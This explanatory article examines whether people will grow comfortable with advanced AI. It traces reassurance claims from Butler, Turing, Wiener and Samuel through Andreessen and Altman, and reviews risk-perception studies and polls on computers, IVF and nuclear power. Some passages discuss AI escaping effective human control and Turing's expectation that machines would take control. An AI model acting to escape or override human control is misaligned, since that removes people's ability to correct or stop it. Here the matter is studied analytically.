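# Will people grow comfortable sharing the world with advanced AI? Public fear, confidence in control, and whether reassurance is justified

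## What is the claim that people will grow comfortable with advanced AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that would count as intelligent if a person did them. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed people at many kinds of thinking and can act with some independence. Public unease about such machines is about as old as the electronic computer. Since the 1950s, the people who build them, and later the people who finance them, have often responded with the reassurance claim, which is that fear will fade as benefits appear and confidence in control grows, and that this confidence will be deserved.

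It contains two predictions about people and one about machines, and they call for different evidence.

1. *Benefits reduce fear.* The more good AI does people, the less they fear it.
2. *Confidence in control reduces fear.* Confidence in control is a person's belief that people or institutions can direct, correct and stop AI systems. The stronger the belief, the weaker the fear.
3. *The confidence will be deserved.* People and institutions really will be able to direct, correct and stop the systems.

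Surveys and experiments can show how benefits and confidence affect people's fear of AI, but not whether the confidence is justified. Even if nine in ten people believe that engineers can switch a system off, someone still has to examine the system and the company that runs it to find out whether that is true.

The predictions about people could also fail, even if benefits reduce fear when other things are equal. As AI systems grow more capable, their new abilities may give people new fears faster than benefits remove the old ones. An experiment could then confirm that benefits reduce fear while public fear kept rising.

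### Comfort, trust and trustworthiness

Being comfortable with AI can mean being at ease with a product, with society's reliance on AI, or with AI more capable than people. Someone can, without contradiction, happily ask a chatbot for a recipe, dislike the thought of hospitals and courts depending on the same software, and be alarmed by the prospect of a machine that outthinks everyone. People's enjoyment of a product is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how they would feel about living with AI more capable than they are.

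People's trust in a system or institution is also distinct from its trustworthiness, and either can exist without the other. Robert Moran, in *AI's Rough Road*, recalls that people resisted entering elevators until Elisha Otis began to win them over by demonstrating a safety brake at the New York World's Fair in 1853. The brake worked, so the riders' trust had a basis. A good enough advertisement might have persuaded them to ride elevators without a brake. People can also make the opposite mistake and climb the stairs unnecessarily because they distrust a safe elevator.

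### Contented animals and giant brains

The idea that people might live happily alongside superior machines is older than the computer. Its earliest well-known form is a letter that Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent to *The Press* of Christchurch in June 1863. The letter, known as *Darwin Among the Machines*, extended the theory of evolution to machinery and suggested that people were making their own successors. In the passage that the blog Rough Type reprints, people become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and man is "probably better off in his state of domestication" than he was in the wild. People's comfort in this account depends on machines that rule kindly and look after them, rather than on human control.

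Butler was at least half joking, and finished the letter by calling for war on the machines. The joke has a serious side in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a fictional author who wants machinery destroyed complains that many people "seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future". This author assumes that people could be content under the machines, and finds that contentment shameful. Butler had therefore already recognised that people might be comfortable with machines they did not control.

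Later reassurance was different because the people offering it were selling or building machines. The first popular book on computers, *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), was written by Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive and computer enthusiast. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *Conjoined Twins* (2023), Berkeley counted even a home-built device with two light bulbs, some relays and two paper tape readers as a thinking machine. The mathematician John von Neumann, who set out the basic design of the modern computer, borrowed the words "neuron", "organ" and "memory" from biology but avoided calling computers brains.

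In the late 1940s, newspaper headlines called computers "giant brains", and many computer builders responded by insisting that computers do not think at all. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US military, discussed these reactions in his essay *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, which was widely read by computer scientists in a 1963 collection. Armer wanted people to stop dismissing the machines. One letter writer in the essay would welcome a "problem solver" because "I'd still be the boss". This response contains both parts of the reassurance claim, that the machine will be useful and that people will stay in control. But the letter writer was comfortable only with a capable subordinate, and gave no opinion on a machine that would not leave a person in charge.

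In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Gilbert Burck's (1964) survey of the field for *Fortune*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser pointed out a weakness in the reassurance that computers do not think. If machines thought as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But a computer did not think that way. It worked only on the problem assigned to it, with no emotional life or competing motives, and this became dangerous once people used it for social, military or moral decisions.

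### Did IBM tell customers that computers only obey?

*Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O* (Rozek, 2014) retells a popular story in which IBM, the largest computer company, used the builders' denial as a sales line. In this version, Nathan Rochester, chief engineer of the IBM 701 computer, came back from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, with news that terrified IBM's customers. Orders for the 701 dried up. IBM announced that it would suspend its AI research and sent out its sales force to explain that "computers can only do what we program them to do".

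Rozek gives no source, and several details look wrong. IBM had already replaced the 701 with a newer model by 1956. The fright supposedly came from a forecast that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, but the AI pioneer Herbert Simon published that forecast in 1965. AI did not vanish from IBM either. Arthur Samuel, the company's best-known machine learning researcher, wrote from an IBM address in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

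Charles Yood, then a doctoral candidate in history, found firmer evidence in IBM's corporate archives, where cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s record the fear of "mechanical brains". According to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, he found that the business-machine industry felt forced into a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress. His account does not confirm the collapse in orders or the instruction to the sales force, so that story should still be treated as an anecdote.

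The campaign mainly addressed a fear about jobs. Yood cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies in which a large new computer affected 2,800 employees, only nine of whom were laid off. That figure makes the industry look a little better than it should, since some companies moved staff to other departments and counted on women leaving when they married or became pregnant. But even an entirely accurate figure would not have shown whether people could control a more capable machine.

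### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

Haigh notes that in 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, thought another fifty years of progress would make the idea of thinking machines acceptable to educated people. But in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing said that machines would probably outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and that people should then expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. In a radio broadcast that year, he considered keeping machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but remarked that people would still feel greatly humbled as a species. His remark suggests that a good off switch might not make people comfortable with AI more capable than themselves.

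The fullest early argument came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) completely rejected a belief he attributed to the man in the street. This was the belief that a machine must always remain open to human interference because nothing comes out of it that people have not put into it.

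Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as the value of pieces and their mobility. Between games it reviewed its record and shifted the weights toward those that had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He meant something subtler by control than the ability to stop the machine, which anyone could have done by unplugging it.

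Wiener argued that people rely on feedback to control what they do. They act, see what happens and correct. A patient with locomotor ataxia has working muscles but cannot stand up, because they send back no information about the body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until too late, because the machine works faster than anyone can follow. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot step in once a machine has started, they need to be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. Wiener thought more capable machines would make the problem worse, because an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and "complete subservience and complete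 intelligence do not go together".

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He had written IBM's checkers program, so he knew Wiener's example better than anyone. His employer sold computers, while Wiener's public standing owed a good deal to warnings of this kind. "A machine is not a genie", Samuel wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have belong to the programmer or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer laid down. He held that anyone who thought otherwise must believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

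This argument works against fantasies of machines waking up angry, but it mostly fails against Wiener. His bottle factory has no will either, yet it ruins its owner by carrying out its programmer's instruction to the letter. The two men disagree about whether specifying a machine's behaviour amounts to controlling it, and on that narrower point Wiener had the stronger argument.

Samuel gave a further argument to Burck in 1964, when he was a consultant to IBM's director of research. He argued that people must understand how to do something before they can teach a machine to do it, so each gain in the machine's ability requires a larger gain in human understanding. He concluded that man, "the great originator" in Burck's paraphrase, "will necessarily be on top". Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building a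 reasonable facsimile of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

Samuel's argument is the most substantial early case that confidence in control would be deserved, but it assumes that engineers must work out how to perform a task before a machine can do it. AI now refers almost exclusively to neural networks that train themselves on large sets of data, which Haigh calls a profound break with earlier approaches. Engineers can train a network to perform a task without first working out how to do it. They may or may not come to understand how later, and until they do, Samuel's guarantee does not hold.

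David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned that people would hand important judgements to machines, and that military systems would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Burck agreed that only fools would ignore this, but he took the existence of the warnings as evidence that people would heed them. He added that a company which surrendered its judgement to a computer would lose to smarter competitors. His conclusion was convenient for a business magazine in the middle of a series on the promise of computers. It can also undermine itself, because a warning protects people only if somebody acts on it, and readers who take comfort from the warning have less reason to act.

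Samuel never changed his mind. In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani in 1981, he called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged the fears largely unjustified. The computers of 1981 had done a great deal of good and had not taken over, though good behaviour from weak machines can mislead people about strong ones. According to Samuel's comments, Wiener had been calm in the early 1950s because machines were at a much lower level of organization than the brain. Samuel agreed that this gap had since narrowed a great deal, but he remained calm. Wiener had become more afraid by 1960, after seeing machines that learned.

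### Asimov's knife hilts

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave a well-known fictional version of this claim. An avowed technophile, he began writing robot stories in 1939 to combat the "Frankenstein complex", his term for an unreasoning fear of robots. Robin Murphy's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (Robohub, 2022) traces the term to Asimov's response to an earlier series by Eando Binder, in which people mistreat a robot because they expect a monster. Asimov's characters overcome this fear because they are confident that robots are under control, and their confidence is justified because Asimov wrote every robot to obey the Three Laws of Robotics: a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that would break the other two laws.

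Outside his fiction, Asimov argued that a robot is one more artifact and that its designers will take the same care they take with others. In a passage quoted in Aberystwyth University's notes on technophobia, he observed that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wiring has insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves. The comparison is fair to the habits of engineers but weaker on the safeguard itself. Anyone can see that a hilt keeps the hand off the blade, whereas a rule against harming people has to work inside the machine's own decisions, in situations its designers did not foresee. Asimov knew this, and many of his robot stories depend on the Laws producing results that nobody intended.

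### Statements since 2015

In 2015 several famous people, including Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, were warning about machines beyond human control. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), written for *Fortune*, presents five replies. Eric Horvitz, then managing director of Microsoft Research, said of losing control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen", because developers would be "very proactive". He also promised incredible benefits in science, education and daily life. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, said that people could easily change direction if new threats appeared. Both men worked for companies that stood to gain from AI, but that does not settle the matter, since Gates had co-founded Microsoft and took the opposite view. Horvitz and Hawkins were both calm because they expected people to correct problems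 in time, but Wiener had questioned whether people could do so.

Marc Andreessen revived Samuel's argument in a harsher tone in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", that it is not alive, and that it will no more develop goals than a toaster will. He called fear of AI a moral panic like those over electric lighting and the automobile, though he conceded that a moral panic may inflate a legitimate concern. But ownership does not establish control, as the bottle manufacturer's case shows, and calling a program mathematics does not settle what it will do.

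Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and he also had a political purpose. He said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay opposes new restrictions on AI and suggests that safety researchers raise alarms because someone pays them to. By the same reasoning, readers should also discount an investor's reassurances. On 5 January 2026 the firm re-released a 2023 conversation about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, so it evidently thinks the argument still holds.

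Moran, who told the elevator story above, states the prediction about benefits most plainly. "As the public experiences the positive aspects of AI," he writes, fear will slowly give way to more nuanced opinion, and AI will go from tool to co-worker to adviser to friend. Moran is a partner at Brunswick, a firm that advises companies on communications, and those companies would welcome this prediction. But he expects opinion to get far worse first, and thinks acceptance will come only after some future event, followed by regulation and new social norms.

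Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so he has as much of a stake in public comfort as anyone. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) relies more on habit than on benefits or control to argue that people will grow comfortable with AI. After some initial shock, he writes, "most of us are pretty used to it", and wonders become routine. Altman does not say that the control problem is solved. The path he proposes begins with solving alignment, which he defines as a robust guarantee that AI systems will pursue what people collectively want over the long term. The essay thus predicts that people will be comfortable but leaves open whether their comfort will be justified.

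The newsletter *Faster, Please!*, which is sympathetic to the idea of gradual change, guessed that Altman wanted to reframe the conversation after poor poll results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed Altman's observation in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, arguing that people are used to AI mainly in the sense that they have found ways to ignore it while they get on with their day. If that is right, the comfort Altman described is closer to inattention, and a single alarming event could end it.

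Not all builders of AI offer reassurance, either. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI in selling advanced AI, and so has a commercial interest in the technology's acceptance. Yet in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) calls it "inherently very scary" that something so complex is happening inside these systems, something their makers can neither fully explain nor predict. Clark adds that this is just as frightening whether the machines are conscious or only act as if they were. Samuel, by contrast, had argued that people would stay in control because they would always understand more than the machines they built.

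## Why do people fear some technologies and accept others?

Cars kill far more people than nuclear power does, yet many people find a nuclear power station more frightening than a car. Psychologists use the term perceived risk for how dangerous people judge something to be, as distinct from how often it does harm. People's fear also depends on whether they chose the risk, how bad they imagine the worst case to be, whether they like the technology and whether they trust the people in charge of it. AI companies therefore may not be able to calm the public just by running safe systems and publishing the accident figures. The benefits of advanced AI and confidence in its control would make people comfortable with it only if they changed some of these factors.

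### Chosen and imposed risks

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had run a nuclear reactor business, tried to use people's existing behavior to estimate how much risk they accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science* in 1969, he compared activities by their deaths per hour of exposure and a rough estimate of their benefit in money. He found that people accept more risk as the benefit grows. He also concluded that, for about the same benefit, they accept risks roughly a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them, such as the electricity supply. His explanation was that people who choose a risk can adjust their exposure as they learn from experience, while someone else controls their exposure to an imposed risk.

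The figure of a thousand depends heavily on how one measures exposure and benefit. Starr's method also treats any risk that people put up with as one they accept, although a family may live beside a dirty factory only because it cannot afford to move. When the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly, in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), respondents generally considered current risks unacceptably high.

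### Dread and the unknown

Fischhoff and Slovic's team recruited 76 participants through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The participants rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. They judged whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm occurs, how well scientists understand the risk, how well the people exposed to it understand it, and how new it is. They also judged whether a person can control the risk, whether it kills many people at once, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people dread it. The calm end of the dread scale was for risks that people have learned to live with, which is where AI will end up if the reassurance claim is right.

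The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds scales whose ratings rise and fall together and replaces them with a few underlying dimensions. For example, hazards that people rated as new also tended to have delayed and poorly understood effects, so one dimension could represent all three ratings. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between hazards. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic described "unknown risk" as covering hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to do harm. "Dread risk" covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people and distribute their risks and benefits unfairly.

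In 1978, the hazards that people felt unable to control were mainly the unfamiliar ones. Controllability had a loading of −0.83 on unknown risk and only −0.24 on dread. A loading runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a scale follows a dimension. When 75 Americans answered the same questions online in 2013, the loadings were −0.34 on unknown risk and −0.88 on dread (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016, *What makes risk acceptable?*). In these data, as in Slovic's later studies, people mostly dreaded the hazards they felt unable to control.

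This is only indirect evidence that confidence in control reduces fear, because the scale measured something narrower than confidence. It measured whether people exposed to a hazard could avoid death or serious injury through their own skill or diligence. Cycling scored 5.42 out of 7 and commercial aviation 2.68. Passengers who have complete confidence in the pilot may still give flying a low score, because they can do almost nothing to prevent a crash. Most people would be in the same position with advanced AI. Experiments that give people some control over an AI system, described in a later section, test the idea more directly.

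The comparison with 1978 gives no sign that familiarity reduced dread in general. Participants in 2013 rated the 30 hazards, on average, as older, better understood and more controllable than participants in 1978 had, but average dread was almost the same, at 2.84 compared with 2.85. Dread may have had little room to fall, because most of the hazards were already near the calm end of the scale. Participants in 2013 also thought the hazards more likely to kill many people at once, which may have offset the effect of familiarity. The samples were small and came from different populations, which could also have hidden a change.

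In 1978, nuclear power stood out for both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it ranked tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, but participants still gave it 5.28 out of 7 for dread and judged it riskier than anything except handguns. Nuclear power no longer seemed new or mysterious to people, but they were still not calm about it.

Greater knowledge can even accompany higher perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that, after adjusting for the other scales, participants gave higher risk scores to hazards they thought the exposed people understood well. Participants were judging the risk of death, and smoking and handguns are well known to cause deaths. More controllable hazards were also rated as riskier in this analysis, although no single estimate is very reliable with nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards. People who learn more about AI may similarly learn about dangers they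 had not considered.

Dread and unknown risk are better at describing how hazards compare on average than at predicting what one person will fear. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people about 24 activities, nine of which reflected newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. The two dimensions reappeared in the average ratings, but individuals' ratings supported them only modestly.

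### Does hearing about benefits reduce fear?

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey also found that the more benefit people saw in an activity, the less risk they tended to see in it. This is odd, because societies tend to ban or abandon dangerous things that have no use. The dangerous things that remain are mostly useful, so risk and benefit should, if anything, go together.

The 1978 study and its 2013 replication found little link between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 hazards. But in both studies, one group judged the risks and another judged the benefits, so a person's liking for a technology could not affect both ratings. The link is much clearer when the same people judge both.

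In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. They suggested that people judge the risk of something like nuclear power from their general feeling about it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad. However, people might have produced the same ratings by reasoning, if they subtracted the benefits from the risks and reported the difference.

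Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments to separate these explanations. In one, 54 students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, either with no time limit or with about five seconds for each answer. Hurried people have less time to reason, so they should rely more on feeling. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.33 without the time limit and −0.45 with it. The difference was in the expected direction but only approached statistical significance.

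The other experiment tested whether people would see less risk in a technology after hearing only about its benefits. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits, and the texts made these sound high or low. The text that presented the benefits of nuclear power as high, for instance, described plentiful electricity without oil imports and did not mention safety.

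The texts changed the judgement they targeted only half the time. When they did, the student's other judgement moved in the opposite direction in 45% of cases, moved in the same direction in 23%, and did not change in the rest. So students persuaded that nuclear power was more useful often decided that it was also less dangerous.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points on a ten-point scale, while reading about low benefits did not raise it. Reading about high risks had a larger effect, lowering perceived benefit by 1.01 points. People gave their ratings straight after reading, so the study does not show how long the changes last. It also does not establish that feelings caused the changes, since someone who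 reads that a technology is very useful might sensibly infer that regulators have found it safe enough to allow.

Telling people only about a technology's benefits can therefore make it seem less risky, as the reassurance claim predicts, though the effect is modest. But the people in these experiments learned nothing about its safety. If people respond to AI the same way, a useful system will seem safer even if no one has made it safer.

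### Trust in place of knowledge

Few people can check the safety of a reactor or a vaccine for themselves. In the 2013 ratings, participants thought scientists understood the risks of vaccines better than the people exposed to them did, by the widest margin of any of the 30 items. Someone who does not understand a risk can still trust the authorities' assessment of it if they seem competent and honest.

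In 2000, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked 90 students about 25 hazards. Students who trusted the authorities saw less risk and more benefit. This link was stronger for hazards the students felt they knew little about, so they seemed to use trust as a substitute for knowledge. In a 2021 review of the field, Siegrist noted that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group, and that most of the evidence is correlational. People may see little danger in a technology because they trust its regulator, but they may also trust the regulator because they already like the technology.

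In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, and their results contradicted the original finding. A further analysis suggested that people rely on trust in the authorities when they feel they have too little personal control over a hazard. The researchers had not fully planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be tested again. If it is right, even people who understand AI well will have to rely on trust when they cannot control the danger themselves.

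Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news events would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant in their community. Bad news had much more effect than good news. Slovic pointed out that bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, whereas good safety consists mostly of nothing happening. The only good news that raised trust substantially was that local citizens and environmentalists had received the legal power to shut the plant down. Outsiders' power to stop the plant apparently reassured the students more than its managers' good conduct did.

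Slovic's good and bad events were not equally important, which weakens his comparison. A serious accident tells people more about a plant than one successful inspection does. In a study published in 2004, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon asked 396 people in Britain similar questions about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people's reactions depended largely on what they already thought of the technology. A public that starts out hostile will appear to lose trust easily, because it takes bad news as confirmation and discounts good news. Trust may therefore be less fragile when people already like a technology, which would help AI companies with popular products survive an accident.

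### How people see AI

Researchers often describe AI as new and hard to control, which would give it a high score for unknown risk and probably for dread. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) cites earlier work for this description. Its own analysis found differences between people that an average score for AI would hide. It grouped 5,255 American adults by their answers to nine questions about AI in a Pew Research Center survey. The largest group was the "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%), followed by "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%), "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) and "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%).

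People who worried more about AI also saw more danger in ordinary road hazards such as speeding and drunk driving. Some of their fear may therefore come from a general tendency to see danger, which improvements in AI would not remove. The one exception was how people compared AI with human drivers, which depended on trust rather than worry. Someone can evidently worry about AI in general and still trust it with a particular job.

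In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. In the survey, 35% were highly concerned about AI's effects on their own lives and 55% about its effects on society. While 43% worried more about society than about themselves, only 2.4% worried more about themselves. Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks would explain this, since people can decide whether to use a chatbot but not whether employers, scammers and governments use AI on them. But people also tend to think that bad things are more likely to happen to others, which would produce the same gap.

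Out of 16 possible worries, participants were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, while the gradual handover of control to AI systems ranked seventh. The top three all involve people using AI against others. Greater confidence that AI will obey its operators would not relieve these fears and could make them worse, since an obedient AI would be useful to an authoritarian government. Participants who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried, although the sample included only one person who claimed no knowledge and ten who called themselves experts.

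Neither survey asked people to rate AI for dread or unknown risk. Its position on those dimensions is inferred from its characteristics, which vary a great deal from one system to another.

### A chatbot, a driverless taxi and an AI more capable than people

A person asked about AI in a poll might think of the chatbot they use to draft letters, the driverless taxis in their city, or reports that companies are trying to build AI more capable than people. Research on perceived risk predicts a different reaction to each.

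Someone who chooses to write letters with a chatbot can close it whenever she likes. A good answer saves her an hour the same day, and a bad one leaves her with an awkward letter. Any fear she has of the chatbot should fade quickly as she comes to like it. She may then also judge it safer in ways she can't check from her letters, such as what the company does with her personal information. Her unease could return if her bank replaced its staff with a chatbot, because she would no longer have a choice.

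The driverless taxi should frighten her more at first, because a crash could kill her and she can't use her own driving skill from the back seat. But a crash would kill only a few people, and anyone can count the crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. After twenty uneventful rides, she may stop thinking about the danger. Her neighbour, who cycles to work among the taxis but never rides in one, has less reason to relax because he bears some of the risk without the benefit. A single strange crash could alarm them both. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* that a small accident involving an unfamiliar technology can cause great alarm because people take the accident as a sign of worse to come. Fear of driverless taxis should therefore decline slowly and with setbacks, though faster among passengers than among everyone else.

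AI more capable than people is closer to nuclear power. She cannot opt out of living with it, she could not protect herself if it went badly wrong, and the worst outcomes would affect everyone at once. Over the years it may come to seem less strange to her but no less dreadful. Uneventful experience should also reassure her less than it did in the taxi, because a few quiet years are weak evidence about a disaster that needs to happen only once. Large benefits, such as a cure for her illness, could still make her see less risk. Otherwise her comfort would depend mostly on her trust in the companies and governments in charge, and it could disappear if they lost that trust.

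These predictions assume she has separate feelings about the three systems. If she has one general feeling about "AI", her fondness for the chatbot could make far more capable systems seem safer, and a frightening story about those systems could put her off the chatbot. The experiments on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives gave people information about each technology separately, so they do not show how far a feeling about one AI system spreads to another.

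## Did fear of earlier technologies fade?

People who expect fear of AI to fade often argue from history. An early example is Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), a report to the Canadian government. The researchers said the car, the telephone and "probably even the wheel" had all met resistance before becoming luxuries for a few people and then necessities for many. The computer would probably follow the same path, but this was "not a foregone conclusion". They thought people could lose fears that came from ignorance, but probably not fears that were deeply rooted or well founded.

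Opinion polls allow a better test of this argument than a list of inventions, because they record what people thought at the time.

### Computers

The computer is the closest precedent for AI, since many people in the 1960s already thought it might be able to think. In *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970), Robert Lee analysed a 1963 survey of American adults and found two views of the computer, as a beneficial tool and as an awesome thinking machine with some independence from its users. The two views were unrelated, so someone who found computers very useful was about as likely as anyone else to be in awe of them.

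This result fits poorly with the prediction that benefits reduce fear, and with research on perceived risk, in which people who saw more benefit in a technology tended to see less danger in it. Factor analysis may explain part of the difference, because its most common form looks for dimensions that are unrelated to each other.

In June 1971, the Canadian researchers surveyed 1,030 people. Only 13% said they had direct contact with a computer, although 72% received things at home that a computer had printed. Of those surveyed, 53% agreed that there was almost no limit to what computers could do. While 62% felt that computers made people into numbers, only 28% thought computers would take over their personal lives. In discussion groups before the survey, some women saw a home computer almost as a rival and vaguely feared it would be able to communicate with their husbands and children.

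Some of this unease may have declined quickly. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), by the magazine's founder David Ahl, compared answers from 1975 with those from a 1971 survey sponsored by *Time* and a federation of computing societies. The share of adults who agreed that computers dehumanise society fell from 54% to 37%. But 92% of adults in 1975 thought that nobody could escape the influence of computers, almost the same share as in 1971.

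The figures may be wrong, because the two surveys reached different people. Ahl surveyed 843 people in the United States and Germany, about a third of whom had training or experience with computers. His results also give little support to the idea that young people adapt first. Only 54% of the young respondents thought computers would improve health care, compared with 79% of adults.

Perry Morrison repeated Lee's study with Australian students and published the results in 1983. The students differed mainly in how much they feared lost jobs, dehumanisation, unreliable machines and the power of computers over people's lives, whereas Lee's respondents had differed mainly in how far they saw computers as a beneficial tool. Morrison suggested that attitudes might have changed over the previous decade, but his comparison is weak evidence of this because it sets students at one Australian university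 against a cross-section of American adults. Wide differences in the students' level of fear also don't show that most of them were afraid.

A later study at the same university shows more clearly that people can accept a computer system while distrusting computers. For *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, Noble and O'Connor surveyed 271 users of a computerised library catalogue in April 1984, a month after the library introduced it. Although 95.6% found the catalogue acceptable, their distrust of computers in general varied widely. But the most distrustful users said they were less likely to use the catalogue in future.

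Two of Noble and O'Connor's questions closely resembled questions in the Canadian survey. The library users tended to reject the claims that computers had no limits and that they could make important decisions better than people. Awe of computers therefore seems to have faded, though university library users are hardly typical. It probably faded because people had found out how much computers could not do.

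Fear about privacy grew instead. Westin (2003), in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, reports that the share of Americans concerned about threats to their personal privacy rose from 34% in 1970 to 64% in 1978. Yet 78% said in 1978 that they had never suffered an improper invasion of privacy. Computers were only part of the cause. The Watergate scandal and abuses by the FBI and CIA had badly damaged trust in government, and people who distrusted institutions worried more about privacy.

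Congress passed several privacy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, but people continued to worry about privacy. According to figures collected by The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, the share of people unconcerned about privacy fell from 18% in 1990 to 10% in 2004. By then most American homes had computers. People were comfortable enough with computers to buy them, but still worried about what companies and governments might do with their information.

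### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, supports the reassurance claim much better. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought that producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. When Gallup polled Americans shortly afterwards, 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. By 2024, 82% told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable.

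The pollsters asked different questions, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but its timing rules out some explanations. Most Americans approved of IVF when only one child in the world was known to have been born through it, so they can't have accepted it through familiarity. Regulation can't have been essential either, since Britain passed its main IVF law only in 1990 and the United States still regulates the procedure lightly.

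Fear of IVF probably faded mainly because anyone could understand what a child meant to a couple who had been unable to have one. The birth of a healthy baby also weakened the most alarming fear, that the procedure would produce damaged children. People who objected could decline to use it, though some objections remained. In Gallup's 2024 poll, only about half of Americans thought it morally acceptable to destroy frozen embryos, as clinics often do when patients no longer need them.

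### Nuclear power

Public acceptance of a technology can also fall, as it did with nuclear power. Before the late 1970s, large majorities of Americans supported nuclear power in many surveys. In *Poll*, an analysis for CBS News, Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues report that 69% of Americans approved of building new plants in 1977 and 34% did after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Approval had recovered to 57% by 2008, then dropped to 43% in March 2011, soon after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

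Accidents were one cause among several. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, 42% of Americans said it made them less inclined to support nuclear power, but just as many said it had not affected their opinion, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. *Nuclear Cognition* (De Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022) points out that in this period oil prices were falling, plants were becoming more expensive to build, and an organised movement was campaigning against them.

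After Fukushima, most Americans still thought U.S. nuclear plants were safe. Gallup's *Majority of Americans Say Nuclear Power Plants in U.S. Are Safe* (2011) reported 58%, and the CBS poll reported more than two in three. But people who consider existing plants safe may still see no reason to build more. In the surveys that Innovation News Network describes, support for new reactors stayed below 50% for nearly a decade.

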